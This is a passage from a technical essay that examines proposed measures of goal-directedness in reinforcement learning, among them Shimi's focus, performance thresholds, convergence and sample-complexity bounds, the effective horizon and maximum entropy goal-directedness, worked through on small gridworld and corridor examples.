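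Suppose the learner works backwards from the goal. In state 4, going right earns the reward and is worth 1. In state 3, going right leads to a state whose best action is now worth 1, so it is worth 0.9. Going right is then worth 0.81 in state 2 and 0.729 in state 1. If the learner works forwards instead, it begins in state 1, where going right leads to state 2. All values there are still 0, so the update leaves the value of going right at 0. The same happens in states 2 and 3, and only the update in state 4 includes a reward.

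| State | Value of going right after a backward sweep | Value of going right after a forward sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both learners have updated all eight action values exactly once. The backward sweep produces the best policy, RRRR, while the forward sweep produces LLLR, in which three of the four actions come from the tie rule. So the number of updates does not determine what the learner has learned about the goal. With each further forward sweep, information about the goal reaches one more state. The learner therefore needs four forward sweeps in total to match one backward sweep, and in a corridor of 101 states it would need 100.

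The uninformative order arises naturally, because a learner that starts in state 1 and walks straight to the goal updates values from left to right. A synchronous sweep does no better, since it also carries information about the reward back by only one state.

This also applies to tasks other than corridors. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, divide a task into layers. The core consists of the states in which some action earns a reward immediately. The next layer adds the states in which some action is sure to lead into the core, and so on outwards. In the five-state corridor, the core is state 4, followed by states 3, 2 and 1. If a learner starts from zero in a deterministic task, one sweep from the core outwards carries information about the reward to every layer, while one sweep in the opposite direction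 carries it only to the core. The number of sweeps a policy needs therefore depends on the number of layers and the order of the updates, and requiring each value to be updated "at least once" accounts for neither.

### Visiting every position in Go

Joe Collman raised a dilemma about the same proposal in a comment on Shimi's post. If the learner has to update each state's value directly, it has to visit every state. He thought this was too strict for Go because a player that had visited every state would be extremely capable, so the requirement would reintroduce competence as a condition. He was not objecting that the task is intractable. If an update can instead reach a state indirectly, the requirement is too lax, because a learner can change its estimates for all states without having learned much about any of them.

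Go has too many states for any computer to update them all. Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions* gives the exact number of legal positions on the standard 19 by 19 board, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or roughly 1.2 per cent of all the ways of leaving each point empty or putting a black or white stone on it. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes how to compute this count by dynamic programming, without listing the positions. A learner needs even more states, since it also matters whose turn it is, and rules against repeating a position make the history of the game relevant. At a billion billion updates a second, a computer would make about 3 × 10³⁴ updates in a billion years.

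Intractability alone would not rule the requirement out, because focus compares policies, and a trained set can be defined even if it can't be listed. But the measure would then have little practical use. Collman's objection that the set would contain only superb players is more serious. If he is right, the requirement excludes AlphaGo, the case that focus was meant to handle.

But visiting every state does not guarantee that a player is capable. If a learner worked backwards from finished games against a fixed opponent and fully overwrote its values, one pass through all the states would give it perfect play against that opponent, as in the corridor. If it worked forwards from the empty board with all values at zero, one pass would teach it only about positions from which it can win at once. With partial updates it may learn even less. Suppose a Go learner treats its opponent as part of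 the environment and gets a reward of 1 for a win. Resigning on the first move starts with a value of 1, and every other action starts with 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of resigning is still 0.53 after six complete sweeps and no other action has a value above 0.47, so the learner still resigns on its first move.

The direct version of the requirement can be both too strict, because meeting it would take an impossible amount of training, and too lax, because it admits policies that the training has hardly affected. Which fault matters more depends on the starting values, the learning rate and the order of updates, none of which Shimi's proposal specifies.

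The indirect version concerns learners that do not keep a separate entry for each state. As Rohin Shah noted in the same discussion, updating one state's entry in a table changes nothing for any other state. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so adjusting them after one position in one game shifts the estimates for a huge number of other positions. Collman's example of a lax condition is that every state's estimate has to differ between at least two moments in training. A network could satisfy this after one adjustment, even if that adjustment was in the wrong direction.

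When values are stored in a table, the same condition can be too strict or too lenient, depending on where the values start. If all values in the five-state corridor start at 0, the best value in state 1 does not change until the effect of the reward has spread back to that state. By then the learner goes right in every state, so the condition admits only the best policy and excludes half-trained ones such as LLLR. If the values start above 0, most of them change at the first update from discounting alone. In the two-state world with a = 2 and b = 0, the value of staying in A falls from 2 to 1.8 and the value of switching from B to A rises from 0 to 1.8, though neither change involves a reward. All four action values have then changed, which meets the condition, and the learner always goes to A.

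Collman wrote that he did not yet see a good general condition. Shimi replied that he was "not convinced anymore by this condition" and had no decent alternative. Shah had objected that a learner meeting the condition could never be surprised by a bitter fruit. Shimi admitted in response that he had not noticed, even as he wrote it, that requiring an update in every state means the policy has seen everything. He was right to withdraw the condition, and the examples above suggest another reason to do so, because a learner can retain almost nothing from seeing everything once.

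### How many updates learning theory requires

Theorists have found that a reinforcement learner needs far more than one update per value. Watkins and Dayan proved that a Q-learner's action values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 if the learner keeps them in a table, the rewards are bounded, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each state-action pair must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first of these conditions on the rates ensures that experience eventually outweighs any starting value, and the second ensures that the effects of chance average out.

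Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that requiring infinitely many trials may seem strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition when outcomes depend on chance. The corridor needs only one backward sweep because its outcomes don't depend on chance.

SARSA, the algorithm Shimi had in mind for building the trained set, also needs exploration to fade if its values are to converge to the optimal ones, because its estimates take its own exploratory moves into account. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that SARSA converges in this way if the learner tries every pair infinitely often and explores less and less, so that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest value. For example, the learner could pick a random action with probability c/n on its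 n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. This probability shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops trying every action.

If exploration never fades, SARSA can settle on a different policy. Singh and colleagues describe a world of three states in which the best action from one state is worth 75.8 to a learner that does not explore, and the alternative is worth 74.9. For a learner that explores half the time, the alternative is better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because the first action leads to a state where a random move can reduce the return. So even with an unlimited number of updates, SARSA's trained set for a goal depends on how the learner explores.

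Using these conditions as a training minimum would again equate focus with competence. They also don't describe every successful learner. Singh and colleagues point out that a learner that always takes the action with the highest value will not, in general, converge to the best policy, because it stops exploring. In the corridor, with all values at 0 and ties going left, such a learner starts in state 1 and goes left forever. Yet they also report that this approach had produced what was then the world's best backgammon program. Ameloot and Van den Bussche study an even simpler learner, which keeps no values. It follows its current policy until it returns to a state without having earned a reward in between, then tries a random action there and adopts that action into its policy. They proved that, in every task where some policy leads to the reward without revisiting a state, the learner's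 policy eventually stops changing, assuming it keeps trying all the available options for as long as it revises anything. The final policy may use only part of the state space. If the starting policy already leads to the reward, the learner never updates anything. Requiring the learner to update every state would exclude such training runs, although they reliably end in policies that reach the goal.

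Research on finite amounts of training comes closer to Shimi's question because it uses a quantity almost identical to his minimum, called the cover time. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes the cover time as the time a learner takes to visit every state-action pair at least once. Because the learner's path usually involves chance, Chen and colleagues define it more precisely as the length of experience needed to include every pair with a probability of at least one half.

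In the two-state world, a learner that chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin needs at least four steps to try all four state-action pairs. It does so in four steps with probability 1/8, within six with probability 0.42 and within seven with probability 0.54. Its cover time is therefore seven steps. This learner is asynchronous, meaning it updates only the pair it has just tried.

Li and colleagues proved that asynchronous Q-learning, with a suitable constant learning rate, brings every action value to within ε of the correct one after a number of steps of the order of

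cover time / ((1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

where the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. In the two-state world the correct values are 10 for going to B and 9 for going to A, from either state. Errors below 0.5 are therefore small enough to guarantee the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 400,000 cover times, or 2.8 million steps.

The figure depends heavily on how the learner updates. Li and colleagues list an earlier bound that Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 for learning rates that shrink in proportion to 1/t. This bound raises the cover time to the power 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

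Chen and colleagues present a sharper bound that uses two other properties of the learner's path. One is the share of steps that it spends in the long run on the pair it visits least, written μ. The other is the mixing time, t, which is roughly how many steps the learner takes to forget where it began. The required number of steps, again without constants and logarithms, is

1 / (μ × (1 − γ)⁴ × ε²) + t / (μ × (1 − γ))

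The first term is there because the learner can't become accurate everywhere faster than it gathers experience of the pair it visits least. The second accounts for the one-time delay caused by starting in a particular place and doesn't depend on the accuracy required. For the coin-tossing learner, μ is 1/4 and t is 2, so the terms come to 160,000 and 80.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the two-state world is far from the worst case. With full overwriting, two sweeps (eight updates) produce the best policy there from any starting values. But Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for the first term, so some tasks do require that much experience with this algorithm. One cover time is enough to try every action in every state once, but in hard tasks it is a tiny fraction of what a Q-learner needs before its values are reliable.

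It would not be enough to set the minimum amount of training from these bounds by requiring the learner's values to reach a certain accuracy. In the two-state world, if every error has to be below 0.5, the trained set contains only the best policy. If errors slightly above 0.5 are allowed, a learner may value going to A at just over 9.5 and going to B at just under 9.5 in either state, in both or in neither. All four policies then meet the standard, including the one that always goes to A.

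## Other minimums: performance, a forgotten starting point, information learned

Counting updates fails because a learner can learn everything about a goal, or nothing, from the same number of updates. Shimi next proposed a minimum on performance instead, in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021). He replaced the single focus score with four numbers for each goal: how complex the goal is, how often the system reaches it, how quickly it does so, and how well the goal explains the system's actions. The last number still depends on comparing the system with a policy trained on the goal. That policy can come from any stage of training, but its expected return has to be some multiple better than that of the uniform random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. Shimi thought this multiple mattered but wrote that he had "no idea how to decide on its value".

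### Beating random play

In the two-state world, where each move into B earns 1, random play earns 5 on average and the best policy earns 10, so a factor above 2 leaves the trained set empty. If both starting states are equally likely, a factor above 1 and up to 2 is hardly better, because it admits only the best of the four deterministic policies. Of the other three, "always stay" and "always switch" earn 5, and "always go to A" earns 0.

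The 2021 version also changes the reward. The learner gets −1 for each step outside the goal, and the run ends when it reaches the goal, so no return is ever positive. If random play returns −20, doubling that gives −40, which is worse, so "times better" needs a convention. The natural one is to divide the return instead of multiplying it, so a policy twice as good as random play returns −10.

The choice of reward matters as much as the factor. The table shows how some policies in the four-state corridor perform under each reward. State 4 is the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and all four starting states are equally likely.

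| Policy | Return if each move into state 4 earns 1 | Cost if each step outside state 4 costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 2.5 | 3.70 |
| RRRR | 9.28 | 1.40 |
| LRRR | 7.25 | 3.23 |
| LLRR | 5 | 5.25 |
| RRRL | 4.75 | 1.40 |
| LLLL | 0 | 7.5 |

Under the original reward, a factor of 2 works fairly well. It excludes LLLL and admits LRRR and LLRR, which are weak but head for the goal from some states. Under the new reward, LLRR does worse than random play because it never gets out of states 1 and 2, while random movement eventually does, so no factor of 1 or more can admit it. RRRL fails the factor of 2 under the original reward but ties for best under the new one, because the run ends before it can step out of the goal.

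Even a well-chosen factor makes the training irrelevant. A learner can start from any policy, so the trained set contains every policy above the bar and no others, regardless of how much training each has had. Focus then measures the distance to the nearest policy that performs well enough. This is still more lenient than measuring the distance to the best policy, by an amount that depends on the task. If random play beats a certain Go opponent once in a billion games, a player that wins once in a million games wins a thousand times as often as random play. Requiring the same factor in the corridor would rule out every policy there.

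John Wentworth raised a more general objection in the comments. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. To use the term, Shimi would have to argue that nothing else about a system could bear on its goal-directedness, and Wentworth pointed out that the post did not attempt this. He also asked why one of the formulas had the highest action value in its denominator rather than, say, that value plus 3. Adding the same constant to every action value leaves the learner's preferences unchanged but changes the result of such a formula. For example, an action worth 1 falls short of a best action worth 2 by half, but by only a tenth after 8 is added to both.

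Wentworth thought that if several conflicting formulas seem equally plausible, at least one is wrong and nobody understands the concept well enough to measure it. He called Shimi's numbers proxies and expected them to break down once anyone optimised for them. Shimi first replied that the formulas at least made the discussion concrete, but agreed after a private conversation. He compared the requirements on a definition to a set of equations, and accepted that if the set has many solutions, it is misleading to present one as *the* solution.

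The performance factor has the defect that Wentworth described. If every move in the two-state world earns an extra 1, every policy gains 10 and their ranking stays the same, but the best policy now earns 20 against 15 for random play. The best policy used to meet a required factor of 1.5, but now no policy does. The requirement could instead be that a policy covers some share of the gap between random play and the best policy, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that share. Someone would still have to choose the share, and any choice sets a required level of competence.

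### Training until the start no longer matters

If the minimum amount of training is zero, every policy counts as fully goal-directed, because any policy can be the starting point and remain unchanged. This suggests requiring enough training that the final policy no longer depends on the starting one, without setting a number of updates or a level of performance.

The number of sweeps this takes is easy to work out when each update fully overwrites the old value. If two learners start with different values and run the same sweeps, they get the same rewards, and their best values in the next state can't differ by more than the largest gap between their tables. Those next-state values are multiplied by 0.9, so each sweep shrinks the largest gap to at most 0.9 times its previous size. Starting values between 0 and 10 differ by at most 10, so the gap is below 0.1 after 44 sweeps. At a learning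 rate of 0.1, each sweep is only sure to shrink the gap to 0.99 times its size, so guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 sweeps.

Requiring a learner to have forgotten its starting values again makes focus a measure of competence. The optimal values are one possible start, and sweeps leave them unchanged. A learner that has forgotten its start must agree with one that began there, so its own values must be close to optimal. If they are within 0.1, the learner never picks an action more than 0.2 worse than the best one, and over a whole run it loses at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 out of a possible 10. In the corridor, the best action is better than the alternative by at least 0.81 in every state, so only RRRR qualifies. Comparing policies instead of values doesn't help, because a learner that starts with the optimal values keeps an optimal policy, and all the others would have to match it.

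Starting values also act like a second goal that fades with training. This follows from a result about reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These extra rewards don't change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora 2011, a note dating from 2003) proves that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose starting values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing action values within a state, as almost all learners do.

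In the two-state world, suppose that both action values start at 2 in state A and at 0 in state B. By Wiewiora's theorem, this learner behaves like one that starts from 0 everywhere and receives shaping rewards with Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. Its total reward is then −0.2 for staying in A, −1 for switching to B, 1.8 for switching back to A and 1 for staying in B. After one sweep with full overwriting, the learner's policy is "always go to A", the same policy that results from training briefly for B with a bonus for approaching A. With more training, the bonuses cancel out, because the learner loses whatever it gained by entering A when it leaves or stays.

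The theorem covers starting values that differ between states but not ones that favour a particular action, so it doesn't apply to the construction that turns an arbitrary policy into a starting point. It also assumes that both learners have the same experiences in the same order. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions unrealistically strict. In practice, starting values influence which experiences a learner has. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. High starting values make that time polynomial in deterministic tasks. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a learner with shaping still depends on its starting action values, which determine whether it can easily recognise the best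 actions even when the potentials are the true optimal values.

### Limited experience with unlimited computation

A learner can forget its starting point without becoming competent if its experience was misleading. This is a reason to separate experience of the world from computation on that experience, since Shimi's minimum lumps them together. Suppose the learner tries each action once in each state, records the reward and the next state, and then plans on this record until it finds the best policy for that record. The starting values, the learning rate and the order of the updates no longer matter.

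In a deterministic world, trying each action once in each state provides enough information to plan optimally. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves this for tasks of fixed length. In the five-state corridor, a forward sweep from zero produced LLLR, while full planning on the same eight experiences produces RRRR. The half-trained learner had enough data to find the optimal policy but had not done enough planning with it.

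In a random world, one try can mislead. Suppose a learner has a single choice between two actions. Action *a* reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and action *b* with probability 0.3, and a failed attempt ends the run. After one try of each action, there are four possible records:

| Record | Probability | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only *a* succeeded | 0.42 | *a* |
| Only *b* succeeded | 0.12 | *b* |
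| Both succeeded | 0.18 | tie |
| Neither succeeded | 0.28 | tie |

A learner that saw only *b* succeed will always choose *b*. It reaches the goal 30 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for random play, so a performance minimum would exclude it. But it chose *b* only because *b* had reached the goal. If focus is meant to identify systems that try and fail, this learner should qualify. None of the minimums discussed so far gives as good a reason for admitting such a weak policy.

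However, training can produce either action, so both are in the trained set, and both would also be in it if the goal were to fail. Whenever chance can produce any record, a rule that admits whatever training *can* produce excludes almost nothing. Telling the two goals apart requires using the probabilities, as Pattern's reply to Shimi suggested. Misleading records also become rarer with experience. After ten tries of each action, *b* has the better record only about 5 per cent of the time, so a definition would have to specify how many tries are enough. The 28 per cent of learners that see no success after one try still get their policy from the tie rule.

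This minimum doesn't solve the problem of Go either, because full planning on a complete record gives perfect play against a fixed, deterministic opponent, just as a complete backward sweep would. AlphaGo knew the rules but lacked mainly the computation to work out their consequences. Such a player will count as less than fully focused under any minimum that assumes unlimited computation.

### How little lookahead many tasks need

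Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan studied how much planning learners need in practice. They assembled 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and small grid worlds, and mapped every reachable state, of which some tasks had tens of millions. They then calculated how well each action turns out if the player acts at random afterwards. Always choosing the action that scored highest on this measure was optimal in 104 of the tasks, even though good players don't act at random.

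The result also helps predict when ordinary learning succeeds. PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues write k = 1 for tasks where the values of random play are good enough. In other tasks, the learner can improve these values by looking ahead, and each step of lookahead raises k by 1. Almost all the tasks need only a very small k.

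A learner usually has to estimate these values by playing at random many times. The *effective horizon* combines this cost with the cost of looking ahead:

H = k + log m / log A

where A is the number of actions and m is the number of random continuations needed for each sequence of k actions. The number of steps a simple learner needs grows in proportion to A^H, whereas in the worst case it grows with A^T, where T is the length of the run. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of training, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

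A low k doesn't always make a task easy. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the exact values of random play still identify it, but random play almost never finds it, and H is about as large as T. The difficulty comes from scarce experience rather than from planning.

The original study covered only deterministic tasks. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by repeating the player's previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the modified tasks, k = 1 was enough to get at least 95 per cent of the way from the worst possible return to the best, and many others needed a k between 2 and 5.

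These results count against requiring a learner to experience everything. For PPO, estimates of the necessary training were typically wrong by a factor of about six million when based on trying every action in every state, and by a factor of 31 when based on the effective horizon.

They also suggest another minimum, that a learner should know how each action turns out under random play and act on that knowledge. The reward then influences the choice in every state from which random play can reach the goal, whatever the starting values were. But this knowledge already gives the best policy in both the two-state world and the four-state corridor, as it does in 104 of the 155 tasks (about two thirds). In those tasks, the least training that makes proper use of the goal is also enough for perfect play. In the remaining third, a policy can use the goal and still be weak, so this minimum would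 separate focus from competence only in some tasks.

### What a trained policy reveals about its world

When Wentworth suggested treating the trained set as the attractors of training, he asked which learning algorithms produce policies that obey Dutch book theorems. These theorems show that people with inconsistent betting odds can be made to lose money for certain. He also asked what could be said about the world models and utility functions that such policies display. Later research partly answers the question about world models, so the minimum amount of training could perhaps be defined by what a policy has learned about its world.

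Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy reveals about its world. They considered worlds with n states and m actions, where each action leads to each state with some unknown probability, and treated all such worlds as equally likely in advance. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward then gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in all states.

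The proof groups the possible worlds by their optimal policy. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, and almost every world has exactly one that is optimal. Each policy is also optimal in an equal share of the worlds. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of their actions in every state where they differ. The second policy then does in the new world what the first did in the old one, so every world where the first is optimal has a counterpart where the second is optimal. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one of mⁿ equal parts, which provides log mⁿ = n log m bits of information. This is very little compared with a full description of the world, which takes 360 separate probabilities for 10 states and 4 actions.

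These bits come from being told that the policy is optimal, so one can't simply require a policy to carry some fraction of them. Without that knowledge, a policy such as LLLL is just a list of four actions, and every such list takes four bits to write down. Whether a policy carries information about its world depends on how it would have differed in another world, so measuring this information would require training the same learner in many worlds and comparing the results. If the learner ignores its experience, its policy carries no information about its world. Suppose a half-trained learner with two actions picks the right one in each state with probability 0.75, and its mistakes are independent and unrelated to anything else about the world. Its policy then carries about 0.19 bits per state, whereas an optimal policy carries 1. Harwood and colleagues leave policies that are not optimal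 to future work.

Even a full account of weak policies would not give a usable minimum, because a policy that avoids a goal can carry as much information as one that pursues it. The worst policy for a reward is the best policy for the reversed reward. The theorem applies to both rewards, so both policies carry n log m bits. A learner that always avoids B would pass an information test for the goal B, and so would one that always goes there.

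Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtained a stronger result about systems that can pursue many goals. Such a system takes a goal as an input and acts on it. The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth D of a goal is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. The system's failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best policy. For every goal up to depth D, it has to succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The theorem states that one can use the system's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition in its world with an error of at most

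√( 2P(1 − P) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to have the system choose between two goals that can't both be achieved. For example, one goal might require an action to lead to a certain state at most three times in ten tries, and the other might require it to do so more often. A competent system picks the likelier goal, so the threshold at which its choice switches gives an estimate of how often the action leads to that state. For a transition with P = 0.5, a system with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 50 gives an error of at most 0.11. At a failure rate of 0.99, the bound is about 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability estimate can't be off by more than 1.

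Richens and colleagues tested the method on learners in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every learner failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates still had a low average error, which fell as the learners came to handle deeper goals. The guarantee is therefore more conservative than necessary, at least in a small world.

They also proved that the result fails for systems that only pursue immediate outcomes. Even if such a system is optimal, its choices don't limit the value of any single transition probability. This is compatible with the n log m result. If a system prefers one action to another, we learn that the first is more likely to reach the goal, which rules out half of the possible worlds. But each action's probability of success, considered separately, could still be almost anything.

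The theorem assumes that the system sees the full state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to systems that see only part of the state or choose actions partly at random. Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem shows that a policy contains a model of the world, not that the system uses it to plan. The method can also miss knowledge that a system has but can't use because it plans poorly.

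The main difficulty for Shimi's purposes is that the theorem assumes competence at many goals and derives knowledge from that. AlphaGo was trained only to win at Go and does not take other goals as an input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Requiring a certain amount of knowledge about the world also wouldn't connect a system to a particular goal. In the two-state world, a system that knows where every action leads is equally able to go to A or to B.

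## Measures that compare a policy with every level of competence

Later measures avoid having to choose a minimum amount of training. They describe how a system with a given goal would behave at every level of competence and score a real system by how well the best of these descriptions predicts its actions. Such a measure must still specify what a system with no competence would do. In Shimi's scheme, it would follow whatever policy the learner started with, which is why every policy qualified when no training was required. Most later measures assume it would act at random.

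### Random play as the zero point

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the most fully developed of these measures. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues based it on Dennett's intentional stance in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For each attainable level of success, measured as expected total reward, they take the policy that reaches that level with the highest entropy, meaning the most random actions. This policy favours the goal just enough to reach that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so it builds in no further assumptions about the system.

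In tasks like the ones used here, each level of success has exactly one such policy, and a single number β, the rationality parameter, identifies it:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ in state s, and Q is an action value that allows for later actions also being partly random. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β rises, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and in the limit it is optimal. Negative values favour the worst actions. If each state offers k actions, the score of a policy π is

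MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) + log k ) ]

The sum is over the decisions in a run, and E_π is the average over runs in which the system follows π. The first term is the log probability the predictor gave to the action the system took. Adding log k subtracts the score random guessing would get.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and makes one move. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor assigns that move the same probability, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the predictions approach perfection as β grows without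 limit, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

In the two-state world with goal B, both states offer the same two destinations and MEG doesn't use discounting, so the predictors are the policies that go to B with some fixed probability p from either state. Suppose both starting states are equally likely. "Always go to B" matches p = 1 and scores 0.69 per decision. "Always stay" and "always switch" each go to B half the time on average, so no value of p predicts them better than a coin toss, and both score 0. "Always go to A" matches p = 0 and also scores 0.69.

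MEG allows every level of competence, including none, without collapsing as focus did. Its predictor with no competence is random play, which by construction gives every policy a score of 0. MEG's set of predictors doesn't include "always stay", so it doesn't matter that some learner could start with that policy.

The same construction deals with trivial goals. If every policy earns the same reward, as with Shimi's goal of all states or a state that no move leads into, every policy scores 0, so goals don't need to be weighted by size. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect, and that scores stay the same if one adds a constant to the utility or multiplies it by any number except 0. Shimi's performance factor lacked this second property, and a measure that fixed β at 1 would lack it too. With β fixed at 1, the predictor's log probability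 for the optimal mouse is −0.13, but doubling the value of the cheese raises it to −0.018, so the mouse seems more strongly directed at the same cheese. MEG uses whichever β predicts best, so doubling the utility halves that β and leaves the score unchanged.

### Scores for failure and avoidance

Because the utility can be multiplied by −1, a policy that avoids a goal as thoroughly as possible scores as high as one that pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits one reading of the measure, as showing how unlikely a system's results, good or bad, are to be an accident. For readers who would rather count avoidance as negative, they suggest a variant that flips the sign of the score for any policy that does worse than random play. "Always go to A" then scores −0.69 for goal B. But the sign depends on results, so a mouse that wants the cheese and confuses left with right gets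 the same −0.69 as a mouse that is afraid of cheese.

The four-state corridor shows how the signed variant treats weak policies. Suppose each run lasts three moves, all four starting states are equally likely, and each move into state 4 earns a reward of 1. Because the moves are deterministic, the predictor gives each sequence of moves from a given start a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Random play earns an average of 0.75 per run.

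| Policy | Average reward per run | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|
| RRRR | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| LRRR | 2 | 1.21 |
| LLRR | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| RLRR | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| RRRL | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| LLLL | 0 | −0.70 |

LLRR gets a modest positive score without having to pass any threshold. It ties with RLRR, which the tie rule had kept out of the trained set. The unsigned variant would give LLLL a score of 0.70 and rank it above both, so the signed variant is much closer to what Shimi wanted.

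However, the scores rank the policies exactly as the average rewards do, and this holds in general. MacDermott and colleagues find the best β using the fact that the score changes with β at a rate equal to the system's expected utility minus the predictor's. Every policy scores 0 at β = 0, so expected utility is the only property of a policy that can affect its score. For a fixed goal, task and set of starting states, signed MEG therefore ranks policies by competence alone. Unlike average reward, it has a meaningful zero and a scale that can be compared across goals.

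MEG therefore misjudges the case that motivated focus. Suppose a Go opponent always gives the same reply in the same position, and random play beats it once in a billion games. A player that beats this opponent four times out of five scores about 16, while a player that always loses scores practically 0. AlphaGo would score high against opponents like Lee Sedol, but close to 0 against AlphaZero if it lost every game. Averaging the score over opponents of different strengths would help, but somebody would have to choose the opponents. Joe Collman made a similar proposal, to score a system over a family of environments.

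MEG separates the two goals in Michele Campolo's chain better than focus does. The learner trained to reach state k does worse than random play at reaching state k + 1, so it gets a negative signed score for that goal. The learner trained to reach k + 1 scores well for both goals. Comparing results can thus separate two goals even if the policies differ in only one state.

### Tests of the measure and the choice of variables

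MacDermott and colleagues tested the unsigned measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They took a good policy and replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. The score for the task's own reward was 2.4 when a tenth of the actions were random and fell to 0.20 when half were.

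In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain the overall drop by saying that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The small rise at the end doesn't fit this explanation. Still, the experiment shows that MEG can account for how demanding a goal is, which Shimi tried to do by counting states.

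If a system's goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score found. In CliffWorld, a search that used a small neural network to represent the utility of each square gave scores between 32 and 35 for all four goal sizes. The scores stayed high because the optimal policies head for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policies better than the true reward does. The search may miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum score. With a goal of one square, it found 34.3 on average, less than the 37.8 for the true reward.

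The score depends heavily on what the utility may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Rohin Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that leave out the actions, such as the state of the world. The score still depends on which variables are chosen. "Always stay" scores 0 for every utility over the current state of the two-state world, but if the utility may also refer to where the run began, the goal "be where you started" predicts the policy perfectly. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it aims at something nobody thought to measure.

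MEG also can't always distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it scores at least as high for some utility function over the earlier outcomes as for any utility function over the later one. They conclude that detecting a distant goal doesn't require looking arbitrarily far ahead, since a system directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at some outcome tomorrow.

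The choice of starting states matters too, because MEG counts only the decisions that a system faces. If every run in the two-state world starts in B, "always stay" behaves exactly like "always go to B" and scores 0.69 for goal B instead of 0. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the world. They suggest that changing the world and checking which utility function still predicts the system might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may be infeasible for large problems.

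### How much more often rewards produce a policy than chance does

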